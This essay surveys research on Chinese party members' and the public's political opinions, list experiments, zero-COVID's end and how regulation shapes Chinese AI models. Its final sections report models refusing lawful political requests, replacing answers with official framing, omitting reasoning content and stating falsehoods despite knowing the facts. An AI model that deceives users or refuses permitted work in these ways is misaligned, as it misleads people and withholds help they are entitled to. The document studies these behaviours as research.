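Ji and Jiang's comparison covers members of every rank, and most members hold no office. The survey of 1,300 officials in Anhui province comes closer to the people who govern. The group included 1,067 party members, and most were directors or directors-general, ranks that are senior within a province but well below the Central Committee. The Government of Canada's review does not date the survey, but the officials answered questions about policies from Xi's first years in power.

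Their answers were much closer to the party's statements than Ji and Jiang's results might suggest. A large majority chose Marxism as their belief system, 80 percent said that China faced very intense and serious ideological struggles, and 58 percent felt that Western ideological infiltration was close to them personally. Ninety percent supported the goals and policies that the party had announced since 2012.

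University students in the same province were much less worried about Western ideas. In a 2015 survey of 200 students in Hefei, Anhui's capital, only 25 percent believed that ideological struggles with the West would be long, intense and complicated, and 38 percent thought that China could try Western democracy and a multiparty system. The two surveys used different questions, and the officials were presumably much older and had jobs to lose. Even so, the comparison does not suggest that people become more relaxed about Western ideas as they gain rank.

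The officials did not simply repeat propaganda, and many could evidently see failures, at least in how colleagues carried out the party's policies. When researchers asked about foreign criticism of China online, 60 percent blamed Western jealousy, but 45 percent also blamed corrupt officials and 32 percent blamed mistaken Chinese policies. Asked what most discouraged people from accepting core socialist values, 31 percent chose corruption and abuse of power, and 24 percent chose the contrast between those values and real life. Between a fifth and a quarter used foreign media for information. About 30 percent supported the socialist system but were somewhat dissatisfied with it.

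Ordinary members can be quite different from the directors in Anhui. In six villages that researchers surveyed in 2016, even the party members had little interest in Marxist theory, which they found abstract and remote from their lives. An average over all members combines both groups.

### How people hide their opinions

All these figures depend on people telling the truth, and some have good reason not to. Asking people about others gives one clue to how honest they are about themselves. Among 296 student party members at a college in Xinyu, 78 percent said they believed in Marxism, but only 6 percent thought their fellow members had "very high" ideological and political morale. The students may have been flattering themselves, or they may have spoken more frankly about the others.

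A purge in 2006 gave researchers an unusual chance to measure preference falsification. On the evening of 25 September, state television announced the dismissal of Chen Liangyu, the party secretary of Shanghai, for corruption. Interviewers for a national survey had already spoken to 119 people in the city, and they spoke to another 281 after the news.

*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) compared people interviewed before and after a purge in Shanghai. Those interviewed after it expressed much more support for the political system, but they were also less happy and more cynical about the law, and their opinion of how corrupt officials were was almost the same. Jiang and Yang argue that if the purge had really raised confidence in the government, answers to these less sensitive questions should have improved too. The same comparison in other provinces helped to rule out nationwide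 changes as the explanation.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that unhappiness is only an indirect sign of political opinion. Chen was a popular local man, and some people may have been sad to see him go without thinking worse of the national government. But sadness does not explain why they then praised the system more. The effect was greatest among wealthy and highly educated people, frequent internet users, public-sector employees, and people who grew up during the Cultural Revolution. Party members are more educated than average, and many work for the state, so they may be among the people most likely to hide what they think.

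The evidence on this is mixed. Researchers find that non-members decline to answer political questions more often than party members do. The two groups may be cautious in different ways, since an official might worry that silence would look like dissent, while a shopkeeper can say that she doesn't know.

### Counting without confessing

The list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in one group reads a few harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list.

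In an example with invented numbers, people who see three harmless statements agree with 1.6 of them on average, while people who also see "I support the national leadership" agree with 2.3 of the four. Because people were assigned to the lists at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.7 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 70 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say yes when an interviewer asks them directly, direct questioning overstates support by 20 percentage points.

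This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 11 points, compared with about 2 points if all 1,000 were asked directly. The method also fails to protect people who agree with everything on the list, because an answer of "four" reveals their view on the sensitive item. In face-to-face interviews, some people count on their fingers, which can show the interviewer which items they agree with.

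Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, ran list experiments online with 1,602 people in spring 2018, just after the legislature abolished the presidential term limit. They asked people how many of the groups on a list they trusted. The list included neighbours, drug users and the police, and one version added the central government while another added the local government. They used a separate list to measure support for ending the term limit. The table compares their results with those of a national face-to-face survey by Wenfang Tang and online surveys that other researchers ran in June and November 2020.

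| Opinion | Survey | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | Face to face, 2012–13 | 92% | 88% |
| Trusts the central government | Online, 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| Trusts the local government | Online, 2018 | 72% | 67% |
| Supports ending the presidential term limit | Online, 2018 | 60% | About 37% |
| Supports Xi's leadership | Online, 2020 | About 95% | 65–70% |
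| Thinks China's system of government is best | Online, 2020 | 85–89% | Just over 50% |

Estimates of how many people hide their views vary widely. Tang found a difference of 4 points. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang cite differences of 25 points from a 2019 paper by Robinson and Tannenberg and 28 points from another team's online survey. Some of this variation comes from who took part, since online samples contain more young and educated people. The date may also matter, because political controls tightened after 2013. Tang's respondents were also interviewed in person, which may have made even the list feel unsafe.

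In most of these experiments, a majority trusted or supported the leadership, but that majority was much smaller than the 90 percent or more found in ordinary polls. The figure for the term limit excludes people who took no side when asked directly, and its margin of error is wide enough that a small majority might have supported the change. Fear also seems to keep many people from protesting. In the 2020 surveys, about 8 percent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as their reason when asked directly, but list experiments suggested that nearly 40 percent of all respondents avoided protests out of fear.

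### Does the difference between members and the public survive?

Comparing members with non-members is still valid if both groups exaggerate their support equally, but it can mislead if one group hides its views more than the other. Ji and Jiang ran additional tests for this and concluded that falsification by members did not explain their results.

The direction of any bias probably depends on the subject. The party officially supports equality between men and women, so members might endorse it out of duty and look more liberal than they are. On checks and balances, the bias would run the opposite way, because Document No. 9 condemned the separation of powers in 2013 and a cautious member who favoured it would keep quiet. This is not quite certain, because Xi has also talked of shutting power in a "cage" of rules, and a member who agrees that power needs restraint may be thinking of the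 party's discipline inspectors rather than independent courts.

Members also appear to be more loyal to the party than the public is. In the 2020 surveys, members and non-members expressed similar support when asked directly, but in the list experiments members were about 10 points more supportive. Members can be both more liberal and more loyal because, as Pan and Xu point out, people who want political reform have often benefited from the party's market reforms, which gives them a reason not to oppose the party. A member who owns two flats in Shanghai might want fairer courts and less censorship but still worry about what would happen to property prices if the party fell.

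### From ordinary members to the top

None of these surveys measured the opinions of the party elite, which is too small for random samples to reach. Researchers also cannot assume that the elite thinks like the membership, because people reach the top through a series of promotions, each of which can favour some opinions over others.

A small bias in promotions compounds quickly. Suppose that 60 percent of new officials favour real checks on power, 40 percent oppose them, and reaching the elite takes four promotions. If opponents are one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, supporters will make up only 23 percent of those who reach the top. If supporters have the same advantage instead, they will make up 88 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same liberal membership could produce a leadership that mostly opposes checks on power or one that mostly supports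 them.

Promotion probably favours people with liberal views in some ways and selects against them in others. The party wants senior officials with degrees, and some have studied abroad, so education should keep favouring people with more liberal views. But superiors also look for loyalty, and since 2013 an official who openly supported the separation of powers would have been repeating an idea that the party had told him to suppress. Promotion therefore very likely selects against anyone who expresses the liberal views on political institutions that Ji and Jiang measured. Its effect on views about gender or foreign ideas is harder to judge. The Politburo named in 2022 had no women, though that may reflect how few women had reached the posts just below it more than what the men in it think.

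A party that screens out people who express a view may still promote people who hold it privately. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet party for three decades before he loosened its control, and few of the colleagues who promoted him expected him to do so. Some Chinese officials may be hiding similar opinions. But Xi has studied the Soviet collapse closely and blames it on weak convictions, so he has a strong reason to find and remove such officials.

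The surveys are also getting old. Ji and Jiang published their results before the pandemic, and Pan and Xu's main data end in 2014. The party has since admitted millions of new members under stricter ideological training and expelled many senior officials whom Xi had promoted. Comparable surveys of officials since 2022 are hard to find. New ones would also be harder to interpret. If one dismissal in Shanghai led people there to exaggerate their support, dozens of expulsions from the Central Committee probably have a similar effect on officials across the country.

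These surveys, like the one on feng shui, measure what people believe rather than how firmly they believe it, so even perfect, up-to-date answers wouldn't show how dogmatic party members are. Members' education doesn't show this either, because education exposes people to more ideas but also makes them better at defending the ideas they already have.

Researchers could measure dogmatism more directly by testing whether people change their minds when shown evidence. They might ask officials and other citizens how strongly they support a subsidy for local AI companies, show half of each group an audit showing that the subsidy had not created the promised jobs, and ask again. The group whose support changed less would be the more dogmatic, at least on that subject. The audit would have to come from a source both groups trusted. In 2006 Shanghai residents barely changed their opinion of official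 corruption after the government accused Chen, but this may have reflected reasonable distrust of the government rather than dogmatism.

The surveys give good reason to reject the idea that party members are the most illiberal part of Chinese society, at least before 2019. They may also make it somewhat less plausible that the party's leaders are unusually illiberal in private, since those leaders came from this membership and share its education. But members' views are a weak guide to leaders' views on the subjects that matter most to the party's rule, because that is where ambitious officials gain most from holding orthodox views or pretending to. The surveys provide almost no evidence about whether top leaders are more dogmatic than the public.

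## Whether public opinion moves the leadership

Surveys can at least show where ordinary people disagree with official policy. The two subjects that matter most for AI are nationalism and opinions of AI itself. Nationalism affects whether China could agree with the United States on limits to AI, and whether it might fight over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Opinions of AI could affect how quickly the leadership spreads its use. But disagreement on either subject changes policy only if the leaders learn of it and have a reason to respond.

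### How hawkish the public is

In *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss used five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found that their views on foreign policy were more hawkish than dovish. Young people may have been more hawkish than their elders, although they may not have identified more strongly with the nation. Internet users and elites were even more in favor of China investing in military strength and relying on it. The elites in such surveys hold influential jobs but are not members of the Politburo.

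Survey answers about Taiwan depend heavily on the wording and on who responds. In a 2013 survey, 6 percent supported armed unification, but in a 2016 online survey, 85.1 percent did. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) suggests that the low figure counted only people who wanted to attack at the earliest opportunity and the high one came from a biased sample.

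Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed 1,824 people in 2020 and 2021 about five policies toward Taiwan, asking them to judge each one separately. INDSR, a Taiwanese defence think tank, lists the policies as launching an all-out attack, seizing outlying islands to force Taiwan to accept unification, imposing sanctions, waiting while China grows stronger, and letting the two sides govern themselves without necessarily unifying. Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that 55 percent supported a full-scale war, a third opposed it, and almost a quarter would accept separate political systems. Only 1 percent rejected everything except armed unification, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Nearly everyone who accepted a war would therefore also have accepted a milder policy.

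The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, and Emory University have repeatedly asked people whether they agree that China should never use force to resolve the Taiwan issue. The Star's *Most mainland Chinese citizens oppose use of force to unify with Taiwan* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and the Carter Center's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* gives the later ones.

| When | People surveyed | Never use force | Disagree |
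|---|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2024 | Almost 2,500 | 55% | 25% |
| July–August 2025 | 1,428 | 51% | 29% |
| October 2025–January 2026 | 2,506 | 38% | 45% or 47% (the report gives both) |

The sharp fall in the last row may be a reaction to the large arms sale to Taiwan that Washington announced in December 2025. It may also partly reflect a difference in samples, because the summer survey was a smaller pilot. The main survey used quotas to match China's population by age, sex and region, but a survey company drew the respondents from its own panel.

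People who refuse to rule out force don't necessarily want an invasion. In the latest survey, only 32 percent supported a full-scale attack even if Taiwan declared independence, though 81 percent supported limited operations against its offshore islands. Half thought force would only make matters worse. According to CSIS, Pan and Xu found similar limits in 2018 and 2019. Most of their respondents wanted China to keep or increase its military presence in the South China Sea, but support for an increase fell sharply if it meant war.

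Party members may be more liberal than the public on many subjects, but they do not seem more dovish on Taiwan. In a 2019 survey, members were more in favour of armed unification than non-members, as were people with more education and higher incomes. The Carter Center found a similar pattern by income: 54 percent of the lowest earners wanted to rule out force, compared with a quarter of the highest earners, though both groups were small. Yet Pan and Xu found educated people less nationalistic in general. Perhaps many graduates welcome foreign ideas and trade but regard Taiwan as a domestic matter. If so, China's leaders come from a part of society that is more open to the world than most but also more willing to fight over Taiwan.

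### Whether people repeat what they have been taught

In *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues reported on a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. Interviewers called random mobile numbers and surveyed 1,002 adults, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Ninety percent wanted China to play an active part in world affairs, and 69 percent said its unique character made it the greatest country in the world. Respondents were divided over what China should do with its power, with 48 percent choosing shared leadership and 41 percent choosing dominance.

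Much of this matches what schools and state media teach, and so do the reasons people give for caring about Taiwan. Eighty percent told the Carter Center that unification would settle a long-standing historical issue, while only 45 percent thought the island's chip industry was an important reason.

But people also depart from the official line. Beijing has always refused to renounce force, and a 2005 law authorises it if Taiwan secedes, so the 55 percent who ruled out force in 2024 were contradicting official policy. In the Chicago Council survey, 44 percent called Taiwan's current government a friend of China, according to Brookings, although Beijing calls its president a separatist. People who were only reciting propaganda would have given neither answer. Fear may still have affected other answers, and the Chicago Council pollsters did not ask about force because the subject was too sensitive.

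On Taiwan, the public as a whole does not appear more hawkish than its leaders, who also say they prefer peaceful unification but keep force in reserve. Some online nationalists are more hawkish. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, flew to Taiwan in August 2022, many of them called on the army to stop her and were disappointed when it held exercises instead. They do not represent the country well. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that survey respondents were less emotional than the Chinese internet would suggest.

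The leadership can also decide how much nationalism the world sees. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, officials let students protest. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, they prevented protests and negotiated. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* describes work by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, whose surveys in Beijing suggest that rising popular nationalism does not explain why foreign policy became harsher under Xi. Beijing is richer and better educated than most of China, but a national survey in 2008 gave almost identical results.

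Public opinion would therefore probably not stop Xi from making an agreement with Washington on AI, and a leader who said that nationalist feeling prevented one would be exaggerating. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that only 17 percent of people in the Chicago Council survey saw the United States as a friend, but most wanted a mixture of cooperation and containment. Smeltz and colleagues also found that 77 percent wanted China to be more willing to compromise within the United Nations.

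### What people think of AI

Chinese people are among the most enthusiastic about AI in international surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from a spring 2025 poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos, although Ipsos may not have published the Chinese figures itself. More than 80 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. Chinese and Indonesian respondents were the most excited, and fewer than half were nervous. More than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 54 percent of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17 percent of Americans.

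These figures probably overstate enthusiasm in the country as a whole. Discussing a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. In that survey, more than 80 percent of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work. Roughly a fifth of Chinese people do not use the internet, and retired farmers are unlikely to join an online panel. The difference from Western countries is probably real, since the Melbourne researchers still found differences between countries after allowing for age and education.

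Public enthusiasm for AI also coexists with fear about work. About half of online adults in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). In a survey by Tencent and Fudan University, 62 percent of respondents feared losing out to people who understood AI better, while fewer feared that AI itself would replace them (刘, 2026, *AI会不会抢走工作？*).

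Writing in Asterisk, Zilan Qian traces this fear to the 1990s, when more than 24 million state workers lost their jobs and many people concluded that anyone who failed to adapt deserved to be left behind. She argues that Chinese people have since treated each new trend as their last chance to keep up. More than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and in 2026 thousands queued to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, despite official warnings about its security. Qian cites figures of 95 percent willing to accept AI and 49 percent who believe it will replace jobs. People who tell pollsters that AI is beneficial may mean that they enjoy using it or that they are afraid to ignore it.

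*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is one of the few surveys that ask about losing control of AI. It covered nine countries and included about 950 people in China. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly agree), so an average above 4 means they leaned towards agreement.

| Statement | Average in China |
|---|---|
| Machines must never decide on life and death without human control | 5.49 |
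| AI will help the government plan and manage crises | 5.39 |
| AI will greatly expand China's economy | 5.36 |
| Uncontrolled AI development may threaten human survival | 4.89 |
| AI may cause large-scale job losses | 4.67 |
| People may lose control of their lives as AI comes to dominate decisions | 4.20 |

Respondents leaned towards agreeing with every statement, hopeful or fearful, which suggests that some tend to agree with whatever they read. They even mildly agreed that AI would help political parties manipulate voters, although China has no competitive national elections. They were also flexible in their principles, rating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention an average of 4.98 out of 7 for appropriateness.

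Official statements are also mixed. Xi warns of AI's dangers while the State Council pushes for rapid adoption. Neither the public nor the leadership is clearly more cautious about extreme risks, because the public's worry is mild and the leaders' warnings have required them to give up little. Official messages express less worry about jobs than the public seems to feel. State media have compared taxi drivers' fears of driverless cars to those of the Luddites, who smashed machines in 19th-century England, and censors have removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). But the recent rulings in favor of replaced workers show that officials take some of this worry seriously.

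Censorship also makes the surveys harder to interpret. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) promoted a survey in which 69 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and attributed this optimism to practical benefits and legal safeguards. If people rarely read about AI's failures, their optimism partly reflects what the government lets them see, and leaders who take encouragement from it are partly responding to the effects of their own censorship.

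### How leaders learn what people want

Leaders who don't face elections still have reasons to keep policy close to public opinion, as the Bangkok Post noted in its report on Liu and Li's survey. An unpopular policy is harder to carry out and may provoke protests. But without elections, leaders have to find out what people want in other ways.

Journalists at Xinhua and other state media write confidential reports, called *neican*, about problems they may not be allowed to describe in public. Government offices and private contractors track online discussion and summarise it for officials. Citizens can complain through telephone hotlines, message boards and petition offices. Protests are the hardest signal to ignore, because protesting is dangerous and few people do it over a minor annoyance.

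Censorship removes less information about public opinion than one might expect. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services in 2011 and checked which ones disappeared. Censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but deleted posts about events that could bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government. Officials could therefore learn which policies people hated. But political controls have tightened since then, and censors may now remove more criticism.

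Local officials also filter the information they send to their superiors. Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal communications from a Chinese monitoring agency and compared its reports with the complaints people had posted online. The agency systematically left out corruption complaints that implicated lower-level officials or their associates, so a leader reading its reports would not have learned about those complaints.

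Experiments show that officials respond to some requests. Jidong Chen, Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help with welfare payments on the websites of 2,103 county governments. About a third of the counties replied to a plain request. Randomly adding either a threat of collective action or a threat to complain to higher officials raised the response rate by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference. In another national experiment, by Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou, officials were a third less likely to help people with Muslim names.

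Senior officials appear more willing to listen when they don't feel under attack. Tianguang Meng, Pan and Ping Yang surveyed 1,377 provincial and city leaders, who were about equally open to suggestions from formal channels and from the internet. Those who saw the relationship between citizens and the state as antagonistic were less open to suggestions from the internet. This seems at odds with the county experiment, in which threats worked. Perhaps a threat gets officials to reply quickly about one welfare payment but makes them less willing to let critics influence policy.

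None of these experiments tested the Politburo. A county clerk loses almost nothing by answering a question about benefits, but Xi would have to admit a mistake to reverse a policy he had personally defended.

### The end of zero-COVID

Zero-COVID was such a policy. For almost three years Xi had presented it as proof that the party put lives first. On 11 November 2022 the government announced twenty measures that shortened quarantine and reduced contact tracing, but said it was keeping the policy. On 24 November an apartment building fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, much of which had been locked down for more than three months. Many people believed lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied.

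Over the next three days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On 7 December the government ended most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home, which in practice ended zero-COVID.

The timing suggests that the protests worked. Xi knew about them. According to European officials, he told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, that the protesters were mainly students frustrated by three years of the pandemic. But the twenty measures came two weeks before the fire, so the leadership was already looking for ways to loosen controls.

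The leadership was looking for a way out of zero-COVID because of its cost. China's economy grew by 3 percent in 2022, far below the target of about 5.5 percent, and provinces were spending hundreds of billions of yuan on testing and quarantine. But the costs had been high since the Shanghai lockdown that spring, so they don't explain why the policy collapsed in early December.

The leaders may have abandoned zero-COVID because it had already failed to contain the virus, rather than because of public opinion. By late November officials were recording about 40,000 infections a day, more than during the Shanghai outbreak. Michael Ryan of the World Health Organization said in December that the virus had been spreading intensively before the government relaxed its rules, because the controls were no longer stopping it. This would also explain why the government reopened in winter, with pharmacies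 short of fever medicine, since it would probably have prepared better if it had chosen the date freely.

These explanations are compatible. The leadership could still have tried to lock down Beijing as it had Shanghai, but that would have been expensive and might have failed, and after the protests it also risked provoking larger ones. The protests therefore probably brought forward the end of zero-COVID by weeks or months rather than causing it. Police later tracked down and detained some of the protesters, so the leaders may have given people what they wanted while discouraging them from protesting again.

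Changing policy so quickly was not necessarily good for the public. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, and many outside researchers estimated that one to two million people died that winter. If the leadership had responded to quieter complaints in the summer, it could have used the autumn to vaccinate the elderly.

Public pressure over AI would probably be weaker than it was over lockdowns. Lockdowns affected hundreds of millions of people in much the same way, and everyone knew their neighbours were angry too. AI might replace translators one year and drivers the next, so each group would have to complain alone. The leaders would still hear about drivers blocking a road in Wuhan. They would be much less likely to hear from the public that an AI system was deceiving its operators, because hardly anyone outside the company would know.

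## How party values are built into Chinese AI models

Chinese law prescribes the values that chatbots must express, so citizens have little say in them. The CAC softened the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* before issuing them in 2023, but they still require providers to uphold the core socialist values, a list of twelve that the party adopted in 2012. The list names prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony as goals for the country; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law as goals for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship as duties of individuals. It gives engineers little guidance, because almost everyone favours values such as friendship, and the party decides what terms such as democracy mean. Regulators have therefore had to specify what violates these values and how to test for violations.

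### From a law to a test score

The Measures forbid, among other things, content that incites subversion of the state, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before it launches. Pan and Xu Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that 238 services registered in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

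According to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, the material a company must send the CAC includes its guidelines for labelling training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. CAC staff then reportedly test the model extensively.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 explains how to prepare. DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it. The standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. Eight count as violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest include commercial offences, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The main text sets the limit on bad data and the 90 percent pass rate, while a reference appendix gives the other numbers.

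| What the tester checks | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in any one data source | No more than 5% |
| Acceptable items in the filtered training data | At least 96% when people check 4,000 items; at least 98% when software checks a tenth of the data |
| Acceptable answers to test questions | At least 90% of 1,000 or more questions, drawn from a bank of at least 2,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95% of 300 or more, drawn from a bank of at least 500 |
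| Questions the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5% of 300 or more, drawn from another bank of at least 500 |

The 90 percent pass rate is less strict than it looks. The appendix calls for at least 50 questions on each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in all. With only that minimum in a bank of 2,000, a model could fail half of the core-values questions and still pass if it got the rest right. The refusal test is harder to pass this way because it concentrates on core values and discrimination. CAC audits also focus on "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment study that Pan and Xu quote.

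A company also can't pass by having its model refuse every question. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The developer therefore has to train the model to answer questions about the political system without harming the national image.

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen wants to release a chatbot. Before copying a website into its training data, it samples the pages and rejects the site if more than 5 percent of the content is unacceptable. It filters what remains and balances foreign text with Chinese text. After the model is trained on this data, annotators write sample answers to sensitive questions, and a reviewer approves each one. The company then fine-tunes the model by training it further on these examples until it tends to give the approved kind of answer. It runs the test questions, trains the model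 again on its failures, and adds a filter that scans what users type. This filter is part of the company's service and doesn't change the model itself, as the data and fine-tuning do.

The standard is formally voluntary, although it supports the compulsory registration. According to *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, it is unclear how closely companies will follow such standards while they rush to release new models. But regulators do intervene. The CAC reported that during one of its campaigns in 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of political content.

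In 2026 the government applied the same duty to AI companions, which imitate a friend, partner or relative. The CAC and four other agencies issued the rules in April, and they took effect on 15 July, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companions may not produce content that violates core socialist values or promotes historical nihilism. An earlier draft also instructed developers to train companions on data that reflected these values and "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

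These controls could affect a model at three levels. They might only block forbidden topics, so that a chatbot refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. They might also add official framing, so that a chatbot asked about press freedom in Estonia lectures the user on non-interference. Or they might change the model's general moral outlook, including its advice to someone who has caught a friend stealing.

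### Forbidden topics

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times for most models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were more misleading than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models.

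The difference in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so lower capability alone does not explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 Measures took effect. This suggests the rules affected refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Most of the models in the study date from 2023.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a more precise method. It used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests when the setting was China, 24 percent when it was a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent when it was an invented place. Kimi, for example, explained in detail how to organise a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one.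 Four American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but they refused only 23 percent of those requests.

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. China's human censors made a similar distinction between organising and expressing opinions on social media in 2011. This pattern fits leaders who put power first better than leaders who put doctrine first, since the latter would have little reason to fear rallies for their own cause. But developers wrote these restrictions, and they may have been guessing what regulators wanted.

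The models were also cruder than the censors of 2011, who often allowed criticism. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Confusing criticism with organising doesn't explain these refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, three of the four correctly classified such criticism about 95 percent of the time. A developer probably risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a permitted one, and it probably writes its own test for excessive refusals.

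Chinese models differ considerably, and refusals can come from different parts of a service. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes between prewritten messages, errors caused by an outer filter, and refusals that the model composes itself. The last kind is the most likely to remain when someone downloads the model.

### Official framing

A model can respond to a question but give the party's position instead of the information requested. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and then about Taiwan. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi gave one sentence on Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the party's leadership. The topic of the question affected the answers more than the country did. The models mostly gave ordinary answers about food and geography but often used Chinese diplomatic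 slogans when asked about opposition parties or human rights, even for countries that had no dispute with China.

The table shows how often the official position displaced much of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

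These figures are rough because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used the American model Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have changed their instructions. But other tests also found official framing more often in Chinese than in English. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in November 2025 that answers from another version of Kimi matched about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The US government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but its results are broadly consistent with those of independent researchers.

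Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models also avoid questions differently in Chinese and English. When the models avoided a question in English, they usually refused outright. They evaded 23 percent of political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would miss most of this.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers compare the two. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The service blocked 12, or 1.9 percent. In another 72 cases, or 11.1 percent, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none. Answers tended to leave out references to transparency, accountability and civic mobilisation. Counting keywords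 is imprecise, because an answer that used synonyms would look like an omission. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller version of R1 often ended its reasoning as soon as it began and then refused to answer.

Official framing also extends well beyond narrowly political topics. Colville and colleagues examined sample test questions that appear to come from the committee behind the national standard. A question about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan is listed under separatism, and one about how controversial art can challenge moral boundaries is listed under subversion. A developer who trained a model to treat such questions as threats would be teaching it the party's view of art and democracy, even if the model never mentioned the party.

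### What remains after a download

Anyone can download many Chinese models and run them on their own computers, without the developer's outer filter. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that censorship remained in two downloaded Qwen3 models. They often stated falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. They were also good at judging which of their own answers were false. These results show that the models had learned the facts and had then learned to suppress them. They don't show how often the models mislead ordinary users, because the questions were chosen to draw false answers.

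*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies patterns of activity inside a smaller Qwen3 model that are linked to particular party narratives. When researchers strengthened these patterns and asked the model what was on its mind, it began to produce the narratives without being asked about them.

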